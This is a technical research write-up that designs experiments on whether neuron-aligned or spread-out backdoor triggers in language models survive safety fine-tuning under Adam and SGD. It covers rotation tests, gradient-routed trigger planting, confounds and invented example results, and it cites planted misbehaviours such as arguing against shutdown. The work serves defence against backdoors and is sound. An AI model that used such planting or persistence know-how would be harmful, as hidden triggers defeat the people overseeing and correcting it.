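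| Alignment protects the trigger | Rotated copy loses the backdoor sooner | Reflected copy keeps it longer | Similar in both twins |
| The difference disappears | No gap beyond the noise twin's | No gap beyond the noise twin's | Similar in both twins |
| Rotation makes Adam forget more of everything | Rotated copy loses the backdoor sooner | Little or no gap | Worse after random rotation |

Every theory predicts that SGD and scalar-Adam twins will agree. After a random rotation, the rotated copy should lose its backdoor sooner whether alignment protects the backdoor or the rotation makes the model forget more in general. The reflection can distinguish these two explanations because it aligns the trigger while barely moving most other features.

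A calculation that takes little compute can suggest in advance which twin will lose its backdoor first. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) approximates the effect of one training example on another under Adam by the inner product $h^\top P g$, which was used earlier to calculate the change in trigger loss from one step. To estimate it, the experimenter runs a few hundred safety batches through each twin with the learning rate at zero, so that Adam's second moments settle but the weights don't change. The twin with the more negative value should lose its backdoor faster at first. The approximation holds only for small steps, so it could fail later in training.

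### A worked example with ten seeds

Suppose that an experimenter plants an aligned trigger and finds these average attack success rates at equal safety loss. The numbers are invented.

| Optimiser | Original copy | Rotated copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| SGD | 85% | 85% | 0 points |

The basis-by-optimiser interaction is the Adam gap minus the SGD gap:

$$(80 - 40) - (85 - 85) = 40 \text{ percentage points}.$$

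Subtracting the SGD gap removes errors that affect both optimisers equally. If the SGD twins match in every run, as they should, the interaction equals Adam's gap.

To estimate the uncertainty, the experimenter calculates the interaction separately for each seed. Say that the ten values are 22, 55, 38, 47, 31, 60, 41, 29, 50 and 27. Their mean is 40 and their standard deviation is 12.8, so the standard error is

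$$\frac{12.8}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 4.0 .$$

With ten seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about 31 to 49 points. All ten values are also positive. If rotation had no effect, so that each value was equally likely to be positive or negative, all ten would have the same sign in only about 1 in 500 experiments.

Pairing the runs by seed makes the estimate much more precise. If each of the four averages came from ten unrelated backdoored models, and attack success rates varied between models with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be $20\sqrt{4/10} \approx 12.6$ points, about three times the paired standard error.

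Each seed should use a newly planted backdoor, a new rotation and a new data order. In Singh's matrix-recovery experiment, the standard deviation of Adam's error was 0.017 between rotations of the same problem and 0.047 between problems. If backdoors behave similarly, testing ten rotations of one backdoored model would make the result look more certain than it is, because it would miss how much the effect varies between backdoors.

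An interaction of 40 points would establish that the basis affects the survival of these backdoors under Adam, but not that the trigger's own alignment is the reason, since general forgetting could produce the same numbers. The trigger's alignment would be the more likely explanation if, for example, reflecting a distributed trigger onto a quiet coordinate raised its survival under Adam from 40% to 75%, and the sham reflection left it near 40%.

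## Comparing triggers planted in single neurons with spread-out triggers

The rotation test rotates only the residual stream, so it cannot change which MLP neurons detect a trigger. It also starts from whatever alignment the backdoor already has, which can depend on incidental training choices. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) revisited the sunglasses backdoor from *Fine-Pruning*, varying settings such as the learning rate, batch size and optimiser. In some versions, the backdoor neurons also responded to clean images. An experimenter who always plants backdoors the same way might therefore never obtain a trigger that depends on a single neuron.

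The planting test avoids both limits by deliberately building both kinds of trigger. Its weakness is that the two networks are no longer copies of each other, so the experimenter must match them as closely as possible in everything except alignment.

### Choosing which neurons carry the trigger

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) planted backdoors in image classifiers by editing the weights directly, which shows that a person can choose where a trigger goes. A person can also make this choice through ordinary training, which suits a harmless test backdoor, such as one that makes the model output a fixed sentence after a nonsense phrase.

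One way to plant a trigger in a single neuron is to restrict which weights the triggered examples can change. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked parts of the gradient for chosen examples. In a 20-layer language model, they let gradients from the word "California" pass through only one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output vector for "California" was closer to that coordinate's axis than any other word's. "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida" also ranked near the top, although the team had not routed them. Training an aligned trigger may similarly align related content, which is a good reason to use a nonsense phrase.

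In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) block gradients at the weights instead of the activations. They calculate every gradient as usual, then set those outside the chosen units to zero before the optimiser runs. This disturbs the rest of the network less and keeps more of the new learning inside the chosen units. They confined a small model's knowledge of Spanish mainly to 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each block, then removed it by setting those units to zero. The planting test can use the same check, since switching off the planted neurons should stop the payload and barely change the clean loss.

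Restricting which neurons can change when planting a trigger can itself affect later fine-tuning. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) reports that pretraining only a chosen subset of weights can make later fine-tuning of all the weights unstable and much less effective. Planting a small trigger is a far milder case, but restricting the changes to one neuron might still affect fine-tuning differently from restricting them to 256. It is safer to let both networks change the same 256 neurons and use a penalty to control how many of them carry the trigger.

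Let $c_j$ be neuron $j$'s contribution along the trigger direction. During planting, the experimenter adds to the loss

$$\lambda \sum_j |c_j|^{\,p},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $p$ determines which arrangement costs less. Suppose that the contributions must add up to 8:

| Penalty | One neuron contributes 8 | 64 neurons contribute 1/8 each | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
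| $p = 1/2$ | 2.8 | 22.6 | Concentrates the trigger |
| $p = 1$ | 8 | 8 | Favours neither |
| $p = 2$ | 64 | 1 | Spreads the trigger |

Cloud and colleagues used a similar penalty to help separate two groups of digits inside a small image network. *Evil from Within* (2023) penalises weight changes so that a backdoor alters fewer parameters.

### What has to match before fine-tuning

Any difference between the two implants, other than alignment, could produce a difference in survival. Six quantities matter most.

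| Quantity | How to measure it | Why a mismatch could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of triggered prompts that produce the payload | A weaker backdoor has less to lose |
| Payload margin | Log-probability of the payload minus that of the ordinary answer | A large margin hides damage |
| Size of the weight change | Length of the difference between the planted and original weights | A larger change may take longer to undo |
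| Clean loss | Loss on ordinary text and on the safety data | A network that fits the safety data worse will change more |
| Gradient on the safety data | Its length, and its component along the backdoor's gradient | The safety data may push harder against one backdoor |
| Layer | Same block, writing the same direction into the residual stream | Different layers may change by different amounts |

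The last row includes the stream direction because a single neuron can write a signal that is spread over the whole stream. If both implants write the same direction, only their arrangement among the neurons differs.

Payload margin is easy to overlook. Suppose a model writes the payload whenever the margin is positive, and the margin varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 nats. The single-neuron implant starts with an average margin of 6 nats and the spread-out implant with 12, and safety fine-tuning lowers both margins at the same rate.

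| Margin lost so far | Attack success, single neuron | Attack success, spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 99.9% | 100% |
| 4 nats | 84% | 100% |
| 8 nats | 16% | 98% |
| 12 nats | 0.1% | 50% |

The two implants' attack success rates differ by 0.1 points at the start and by 82 points after each implant has lost 8 nats. An experimenter who matched the implants only on attack success rate would conclude that spreading a trigger protects it, even though fine-tuning damaged both equally.

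Real backdoors show effects of this size. Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoor in a coding model, measured each variant's strength as the negative log of its backdoor loss, and fine-tuned them all on clean data. Among variants whose gradients were about equally compatible with the clean data, the attack success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest to as much as 95% for the strongest. A difference that large could easily mask an effect of alignment.

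They also compared variants of similar strength, with one group near 13 and another near 14.6. These values correspond to typical payload probabilities of about 0.9999975 and 0.9999996, so the matching has to use logarithms. The same grouping method suits the planting test. The experimenter can plant extra backdoors, measure them all, and keep only the pairs that match. The pairs should be chosen before any safety fine-tuning to avoid favouring one result.

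The gradient measurements should cover all the network's weights. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) reports that freezing some of a safety-tuned model's weights did not adequately preserve its safe behaviour during further training, and suggests that this behaviour is spread across many weights. A planted trigger also depends on weights outside the planted neurons, such as those in the attention heads that combine the trigger's words.

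The experimenter can safely match triggers on the length of the safety gradient and on its component along the backdoor's gradient, because neither depends on the axes. Adam's rescaled step does depend on the axes, and it is the main way alignment could affect survival. Keeping only pairs whose payloads Adam's first steps would weaken equally could therefore remove the effect under study.

### Why realistic implants never match exactly

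A trigger made of two words requires the network to compute an AND, meaning a signal that appears only when both words are present. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, compare two ways to do this. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when the words are present and 0 otherwise, one ReLU neuron computes the AND exactly:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

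The $-1$ is the neuron's threshold. It cancels the input from either word alone, so the neuron stays silent unless both appear.

A spread-out trigger uses many neurons that each read a random set of features and activate when at least two of them are present. A later layer averages all the neurons that read both trigger words. Suppose there are 100 such neurons, and ten of them also read a third feature, such as capital letters. If a text contains the first word and capital letters but not the second word, those ten neurons each output 1. The average is then 0.1, whereas a single-neuron trigger would output 0. If all three features are present, the average is 1.1 instead of 1.

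Using more neurons reduces this interference, but slowly. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, halving the error takes roughly four times as many neurons. Adjusting the weights cannot remove the difference in general, because applying a threshold to each signal and then adding the results is not the same as adding the signals first. For example, ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3, but ReLU(3 − 2) is 1.

The interference also changes how the implants respond to fine-tuning. Because of the 0.1 response, some of the spread-out neurons receive gradients from clean text, while the single neuron receives none. Two implants can therefore match on every triggered prompt and still receive different gradients from the safety data.

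Spreading a trigger over many neurons and sharing those neurons with clean features are separate properties, and the experiment should vary them separately. Sharing may affect survival, since in *Fine-Pruning*, fine-tuning weakened the traffic-sign backdoor much more when the backdoor shared neurons with clean behaviour. Looking at individual neurons is not enough to measure this overlap, because a rotation can make neurons respond to several features even when the features' directions are at right angles (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). The experimenter should therefore also measure how much clean activity lies along the trigger's direction.

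### Clones of a single neuron

Exact matching is possible in one artificial case, where $k$ identical clones replace a single ReLU neuron. If the neuron has incoming weights $w$, including its threshold, and outgoing weights $v$, each clone has weights $w/\sqrt k$ and $v/\sqrt k$. Each clone then contributes $1/k$ of the original signal, so the network computes the same function, and the total squared size of the weights stays the same.

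Under SGD, each clone's gradient is the original neuron's gradient divided by $\sqrt k$, so the clones remain scaled copies of the original neuron and the two networks behave identically throughout training. Under Adam, a clone's weight moves by about $\eta$ per step, as the original neuron's weight would. Since the clone's weight is $\sqrt k$ times smaller, this is equivalent to moving the original weight by $\sqrt k\,\eta$. With 64 clones, the trigger therefore changes eight times as fast as it would in a single neuron. If the safety data never activates the trigger, its gradient is zero and neither version changes.

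The clones are in effect a rotated version of one active neuron and $k-1$ empty ones. Rotating MLP neurons usually changes the network's function, but this rotation does not because the empty neurons do nothing. The method fails in most current language models because their smooth nonlinearities do not permit rescaling. It could still serve as a calibration test in a small ReLU transformer, with SGD as an exact control.

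The result also shows why it matters whether a trigger shares weights with clean behavior. Earlier, a weak but steady safety gradient made an aligned trigger fade faster than a spread-out one, because strong clean gradients dominated the spread-out trigger's weights. The clones carry only the trigger, so the prediction reverses and the spread-out trigger moves faster.

### Varying the number of neurons and rotating the gradients

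For realistic implants, the experimenter can plant triggers in 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 neurons and match them as closely as possible. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) varied the number of target neurons from 1 to 50 for a different kind of backdoor. A steady trend in survival across all five sizes would be harder to attribute to one badly matched pair. The trend should also remain when the experimenter matches the triggers on a different combination of measures. A mismatch that grows with the number of neurons, such as interference, could still produce this trend.

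Rotating Adam's gradients gives a stronger check because it compares each implant with itself. The experimenter fine-tunes one copy with ordinary Adam and another with Adam run on gradients rotated across that layer's MLP neurons. Both copies start with identical weights, so their margins, clean losses and gradients match exactly. Invented results might look like this:

| Implant | Attack success after ordinary Adam | After Adam on rotated gradients |
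|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | 80% | 50% |
| 256 neurons | 52% | 50% |

Here the gap between the implants falls from 28 points to zero once Adam's axes are no longer aligned with the neurons' own axes, so that alignment explains the gap. If the single-neuron implant had stayed at 80% in both runs, some other difference between the implants would have to explain the gap.

The rotation affects every neuron in the layer, including those unrelated to the trigger. It mixes weights that connect the same stream coordinate to different neurons, and Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of mixing causes some slowdown. The copies therefore need to be compared at equal safety loss, as in the rotation test.

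### What each design can establish

| | Rotation test | Planting test |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour before fine-tuning | Identical on every input | Similar on the measures chosen for matching |
| Alignment it can change | In the residual stream | In the residual stream and among MLP neurons |
| Expected gap under SGD | None | Possibly large |
| Origin of the trigger's arrangement | Ordinary planting, then a rotation | Built for the experiment |
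| Main rival explanation of a gap under Adam | Other features lost their alignment too | The implants differ in something unmatched |

The rotation test provides cleaner causal evidence than the planting test, but only about the residual stream. The planting test covers neurons, though a gap in attack success rate between the two triggers under Adam means little without the gap under SGD for comparison. If the single-neuron trigger's success rate is 30 points higher than the spread-out trigger's under Adam and 20 points higher under SGD, most of the gap under Adam probably comes from differences between the implants.

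In the residual stream, the experimenter can study alignment with both designs and check one against the other. Gradient routing can plant one trigger on a single stream coordinate and another across many, and a rotation can then turn the first into a distributed trigger. If planting and rotation produce gaps of similar size, the matching procedure probably works, and we can put more trust in its results for MLP neurons. If only the planted pair shows a gap, the matching has probably missed something.

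If the check succeeds and aligned triggers outlast distributed ones under Adam, both in the stream and among the neurons, alignment would be a plausible general cause of survival, and rotating a model before safety fine-tuning would be worth testing as a defence. If aligned triggers fade sooner in both places, the same rotation could make backdoors harder to remove.

An effect in the stream but not among the neurons would suggest that Adam's treatment of stream coordinates matters and the number of trigger neurons does not. An effect among the neurons but not in the stream would be harder to interpret. It could mean that silent neurons protect a trigger and stream coordinates cannot, since clean text nearly always sends some gradient through the stream. It could also come from interference or another mismatch between the implants. The runs with rotated gradients would help to separate these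 explanations.

The two designs could find opposite effects without contradicting each other. A silent neuron may protect its trigger from Adam, while a quiet stream coordinate with a weak, steady gradient exposes its trigger to full-sized steps. "Neuron-aligned" would then be too broad a category to predict survival, and researchers would have to measure the gradient that safety data produces on each trigger's weights.

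## What could mislead these experiments, and the controls

Many things besides neuron alignment can make one copy's backdoor outlast another's. Some of them, such as a mistake in the rotation code, also make SGD twins diverge, so the SGD runs reveal them. Confounds that act only through Adam, or only in how the experimenter interprets the results, are more dangerous because the SGD twins still agree perfectly.

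### Slower learning after rotation

If rotation makes Adam learn the safety data more slowly, the rotated copy will have changed less than the unrotated one after the same number of steps. Its backdoor will tend to survive for that reason alone, and the experimenter may conclude that spreading a trigger out protects it.

Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the unrotated copy's attack success rate steadily, from 100% at step 400 to 40% at step 1,000, and that the rotated copy needs 16% more steps to make the same progress, as GPT-2 did after all its weights were rotated. At step 1,000, the rotated copy is where the unrotated copy was at step 862, so its attack success rate is 54%. This 14-point gap comes from slower training and has nothing to do with the trigger. Rotating only the residual stream should slow training much less, but it may still slow it somewhat.

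An unfinished run can give a misleadingly low error. In one of Singh's matrix-recovery experiments, an optimiser that uses only the sign of its averaged gradient seemed to recover the hidden matrix almost perfectly, with an error of 0.009, but the run had stalled before fitting the data. When a decaying learning rate allowed the run to finish, the error rose to 0.445.

Comparing the copies at equal safety loss removes this confound only if the loss has room to fall. A backdoored model usually answers ordinary requests well already. If its safety loss is nearly flat, random fluctuations determine which checkpoint first reaches the chosen value, and the two matched checkpoints can be hundreds of steps apart. Safety answers in a style unfamiliar to the model give the loss further to fall, and measuring the loss on a large, fixed test set reduces the fluctuations. The experimenter should also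 report the number of steps, because Adam's noisy updates keep changing the weights after the loss has levelled off.

### Adam and SGD at different learning rates

The same learning rate produces steps of very different sizes under Adam and SGD. If 80% of triggered inputs still produce the payload after SGD and 40% after Adam, SGD may simply have trained the network less.

Setting SGD's learning rate too low hardly affects the rotation test, because the SGD twins agree at any learning rate. But in the planting test, both implants would then survive SGD at nearly 100%, and the gap between them would be close to zero even if the experimenter had matched them badly. The experimenter would then attribute the whole gap under Adam to alignment.

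Each optimiser needs a sweep of learning rates, because testing only one rate can reverse the result of a comparison. Liu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same mathematics data. At the learning rate where each method learned best, LoRA seemed to learn less and forget less. Across all the rates, however, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that learned at least as much and forgot less. The rule for choosing the rate also matters. Singh compared Adam with gradient descent on two hyperspectral images at two sampling densities. With rates chosen by training loss, gradient descent had the lower test error in all four cases. With rates chosen by test error, each optimiser did better in one case, and the other two were too close to call.

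A fair comparison of different optimisers needs pairs of checkpoints that match on both safety loss and capability loss, meaning the rise in loss on general text. Geetika and colleagues compared optimisers at the same fine-tuning loss, and Muon-based methods still caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting of general web text as AdamW in one small model and 2.1 times as much in another. If the sweep contains no matching pair, the experiment cannot fairly compare the optimisers.

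Forgetting also depended strongly on the fine-tuning data. It was usually greatest with code or mathematics and least with music, so a result from one safety dataset may not hold for another.

### The optimiser that planted the backdoor

A backdoor planted with Adam may be fitted to the parameter axes along which Adam scales its updates, just as models forget least when they are fine-tuned with the optimiser used in pretraining. Rotation would destroy that fit, so the rotated copy would lose its backdoor sooner. This would make it look as if the trigger's alignment with neurons had protected the backdoor in the unrotated model.

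One control is to plant backdoors with both Adam and scalar-Adam and to remove each with both. However, the planted models will differ in more than their axes, and other differences in the starting weights can also affect forgetting. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports one comparison, at equal fine-tuning loss, in which pretraining that kept the loss low under small disturbances of the weights reduced later forgetting by 80%. To check for such a difference, the experimenter can add random noise of a fixed total size to each planted model and measure how far the payload's log-probability falls. Random noise has no preferred axes, so the fall should be the same on average for twins, but it may differ between models planted with different optimisers.

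A cleaner design uses Adam throughout and crosses only the axes. The experimenter plants one backdoor in the original network and another in a rotated copy, then fine-tunes each in both sets of axes. These attack success rates are invented:

| Planted in | Fine-tuned in | If a match with the planting axes protects the backdoor | If only the fine-tuning axes matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | Original axes | 80% | 80% |
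| Original axes | Rotated axes | 50% | 50% |
| Rotated axes | Original axes | 50% | 80% |
| Rotated axes | Rotated axes | 80% | 50% |

The ordinary rotation test can't distinguish between the explanations because it covers only the top two rows, where their predictions agree. If the results match the last column, the original axes are special for some reason other than neuron alignment, probably because the model was pretrained with Adam in those axes.

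### Gradient clipping and weight decay

Global-norm clipping shortens the whole gradient if it is longer than a limit $c$:

$$C(g) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right) g .$$

A rotation preserves length, so $C(Qg) = Q\,C(g)$, and twins trained with SGD remain rotated copies of each other. Weight decay is also harmless if it applies the same shrinkage factor to all the weights that the rotation mixes.

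Per-coordinate clipping limits each entry separately, so its effect depends on the axes. For example, the rotation in the earlier two-coordinate check turns the gradient (3, 4) into (0, 5). With a limit of 1, clipping turns (3, 4) into (1, 1) and (0, 5) into (0, 1). These clipped gradients have different lengths, so they are no longer related by a rotation.

| Clipping | Original copy | Rotated copy | Rotated copy, turned back |
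|---|---|---|---|
| Global norm | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Per coordinate | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

In a real model, the clipping might affect only one of the twins. Zhang and colleagues recorded the largest gradient entry over 1,000 batches in a trained GPT-2. It was 0.883 in the stored axes, 0.105 after they rotated the weights leading into each neuron, and 0.015 after they rotated all the weights together. A limit of 0.2 per entry would have changed some gradients in the stored axes and none in the rotated ones. Singh found that replacing per-coordinate clipping with global-norm clipping in a variant of Adam lowered the matrix-recovery error from 0.347 to 0.219.

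### Other settings that depend on the axes

Trainable normalisation gains cause a similar fault, but the SGD twins will diverge if the experimenter forgets to fold and freeze them.

If both copies keep Adam's averages from the planting run, Adam will divide the rotated copy's new gradients by gradient sizes from different coordinates. Suppose a weight's old gradients were about 0.01 and its new gradient is a steady 1. With Adam's default constants, its steps would grow to about 6.5 times the learning rate before the second-moment average adjusted. Such steps could damage the rotated copy's backdoor and make alignment look protective. A test with plain SGD can't reveal this problem, because plain SGD stores no optimiser state.

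Starting both copies with a fresh optimiser state keeps Adam from using old averages that no longer match the parameters, and raising the learning rate gradually makes its large first steps smaller. The reordered copy can reveal this error because, under Adam, it should match the original apart from rounding unless the old averages stayed in their old order.

Adam's constant $\epsilon$ can hide a real effect if it is set high, but even the default value can produce a false one. At the default, the weights of an aligned trigger may have gradients below $\epsilon$ and barely move, while in the rotated copy the same weights are mixed with others that have much larger gradients. The aligned trigger would then survive only because of $\epsilon$. Repeating the test with $\epsilon$ a hundred times larger and a hundred times smaller would reveal this.

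Rotation can make rounding coarser because it spreads the stream's few very large values across all coordinates. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is 640 and the rest are around 1. After a Hadamard rotation, the 640 contributes 10 or −10 to every coordinate. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores numbers of that size in steps of 0.0625, compared with 0.0078 for numbers just above 1, so the rotated copy rounds most coordinates eight times as coarsely.

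Rounding the weights can be worse. Adding 0.00001 to a bfloat16 weight of 0.02 changes nothing, because neighbouring numbers are 0.00012 apart, but the same update does change a weight of 0.001. An aligned trigger stored in a few large weights could therefore stay fixed while one spread over many smaller weights fades. Keeping the weights in single precision largely avoids this. If the SGD twins still disagree, the experimenter can repeat the first few steps in double precision. If the gap doesn't shrink, it comes from a mistake rather than rounding. In Singh's runs, the gap between equivariant twins after one step was about $10^{-7}$ in single precision and $10^{-15}$ in double precision.

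When LoRA is trained with Adam, the results also depend on the adapter's internal axes. An experimenter who has to use LoRA can train several adapters whose starting matrices differ only by an internal rotation, and measure how much backdoor survival varies among them. A gap between the stream twins would be evidence about the trigger only if it were larger than this variation.

### Misreading what remains of the backdoor

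An attack success rate near 0% or 100% hides differences that the payload's log-probability would show. The success rate can also count behaviour that no longer depends on the trigger. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend also measuring a planted behaviour on matching inputs without the trigger. If a copy writes the payload on 60% of triggered prompts and 20% of untriggered ones, the behaviour no longer depends entirely on the trigger.

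Fine-tuning can suppress a behavior long before it removes the underlying ability, so suppression can be mistaken for removal. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several ways, for example six. They then fine-tuned the models on sentences that used only some of these expansions, for example three. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions. But when an omitted expansion appeared in the input, the models still treated it as equivalent to the remaining ones, and they kept this ability for orders of magnitude more training steps. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

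The time to suppression was proportional to $1/\eta$, and the time until the internal representations faded was proportional to $1/\eta^2$, as expected if noise in Adam's steps gradually erases them. Running the backdoor twins at two learning rates might therefore show which process causes the difference between them. The two settings are not fully comparable, because the fine-tuning sentences directly discouraged the deleted expansions, whereas safety data never contains the trigger.

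Luo and colleagues measured the representations with a similarity score that first rescales each coordinate separately. That score depends on the axes, so it could give different values for twins that compute the same function. Experiments that use it should first rotate the second copy's activations back. Relearning the backdoor with SGD avoids this problem and directly tests whether the mechanism remains.

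Backdoors sometimes return as training continues, so measuring at one checkpoint is not enough. The experimenter should choose a range of checkpoints in advance, compare averages over that range, and report how many runs had a backdoor that returned.

Variation between seeds can also create a false effect. In one of Singh's settings, nine runs of the same optimiser had errors ranging from 0.14 to 0.90. A tenth never fitted the data, and including it would have lowered the average error from 0.665 to 0.615. Experimenters should therefore fix the rule for excluding failed runs before they see the backdoor results. More seeds reduce uncertainty only about the model tested, so the experiment needs at least two model families and preferably more than one size.

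### General forgetting

Rotation may make the model forget more of everything when it is trained with Adam, including the backdoor. The average loss on general text is too insensitive to rare behaviours to rule this out. A better comparison is a harmless behaviour as rare as the backdoor, such as a fixed answer to a question about an invented town. The experimenter plants it in the same run as the backdoor with the same number of examples, brings it to the same log-probability margin and leaves it out of the safety data.

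Suppose that both behaviours start with a margin of 12 nats over the ordinary answer, and that fine-tuning with Adam reduces the margins by these invented amounts:

| Behaviour | Margin lost, original copy | Margin lost, rotated copy | Extra loss after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 4 nats | 8 nats | 4 nats |
| Rare harmless behaviour | 3 nats | 6.5 nats | 3.5 nats |

Only 0.5 of the 4 nats of extra loss is specific to the backdoor. Without the second row, all 4 nats would look like an effect of the trigger's alignment.

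The comparison behaviour's signal must start out spread across many neurons. If it were aligned with individual neurons too, rotation would spread both signals. Equal weakening of the two behaviours could then mean either that the model forgot more in general or that alignment had protected both. The selective reflection can spread the comparison behaviour's signal beforehand without changing what the network does.

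A control model can help separate the effects of learning the payload from the other effects of the planting run. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five unwanted behaviours, such as arguing against being shut down, planted in an eight-billion-parameter model. Each appears only when the system prompt suggests little oversight. Every planted model has a partner trained on the same user prompts but with good answers throughout. In the rotation test, such a partner would be trained on the trigger equally often but never on the payload. If rotation made the partner forget just as much general knowledge, the backdoor could not have caused that forgetting.

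### Planted and natural behaviours

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that natural misbehaviour is hard to study because researchers often don't know the ground truth and can't easily control confounding variables. Planting the misbehaviour solves both problems, but it can damage the model in ways that the attack success rate doesn't show. Wang and colleagues compared two models that each showed a planted quirk on 71% of the target prompts. One answered ordinary chat messages normally, but the other kept repeating itself.

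If planting a backdoor damages the model, safety fine-tuning also has to repair that damage. This could produce larger gradients than in a healthy model, and the backdoor might then fade unusually fast. Planted models should therefore match their base model on conversation and general knowledge. Wang and colleagues reduce the damage by averaging the planted model's parameters with the base model's, counting the planted model just enough to keep the planted behaviour. For the rotation test, the experimenter has to do this averaging before making the copies.

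Even an undamaged model with a planted backdoor may be a poor stand-in for one that misbehaves naturally. A backdoor with a fixed payload only needs to produce one memorised sentence, while a habit such as resisting shutdown needs suitable words in every new conversation and probably involves more of the network. Natural misbehaviour may also appear on ordinary requests, where safety examples train directly against it, whereas a planted backdoor's trigger never appears in the safety data.

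*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that misbehave only in certain contexts, like backdoored models, but learned to do so incidentally from their training data. The rotation test needs only a reliable way to bring out the behaviour, so it would work on these models too. If the results matched those from planted backdoors, that would be the best available evidence that the findings extend to behaviours nobody planted.

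The SGD result applies to natural behaviours as well as planted ones, because the proof covers every behaviour of the network. For Adam, the relationship between survival and two measurable quantities, the signal's alignment and the gradient that safety data puts on its weights, might also hold for natural behaviours. If a natural behaviour falls outside the range of the planted ones on either quantity, the experiments give no basis for predicting how long it will last.

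### The confounds in order of severity

This ranking puts confounds higher if they could reverse the conclusion or if the SGD twins would not reveal them.

| Rank | Confound | What it could do to the conclusion | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General forgetting | Pass for an effect of the trigger's alignment | An equally rare, distributed harmless behaviour |
| 2 | Slower learning after rotation | Make spreading a trigger look protective | Comparison at equal safety loss |
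| 3 | Unequal training by Adam and SGD in the planting test | Give alignment the credit for mismatched implants | Learning-rate sweeps, with equal safety and capability loss |
| 4 | Few seeds or a single model | Produce an effect that does not replicate | Ten seeds, several models, exclusion rules fixed in advance |
| 5 | Planting optimiser | Pass for protection by alignment | Crossing the planting and fine-tuning axes |
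| 6 | Suppression or returning backdoors | Count an intact backdoor as removed | Relearning test and a range of checkpoints |
| 7 | Planted backdoors unlike natural behaviour | Limit a correct result to planted backdoors | Repeating the test on incidentally learned behaviour |
| 8 | Old optimiser state, $\epsilon$ or LoRA's internal axes | Create or hide a gap under Adam | Fresh state, several values of $\epsilon$, full fine-tuning |
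| 9 | Attack success rates near 0% or 100% | Hide a real difference | Log-probability of the payload |
| 10 | Trainable gains, per-coordinate clipping or rounding | Create a gap under any optimiser | SGD twins, which expose the fault |
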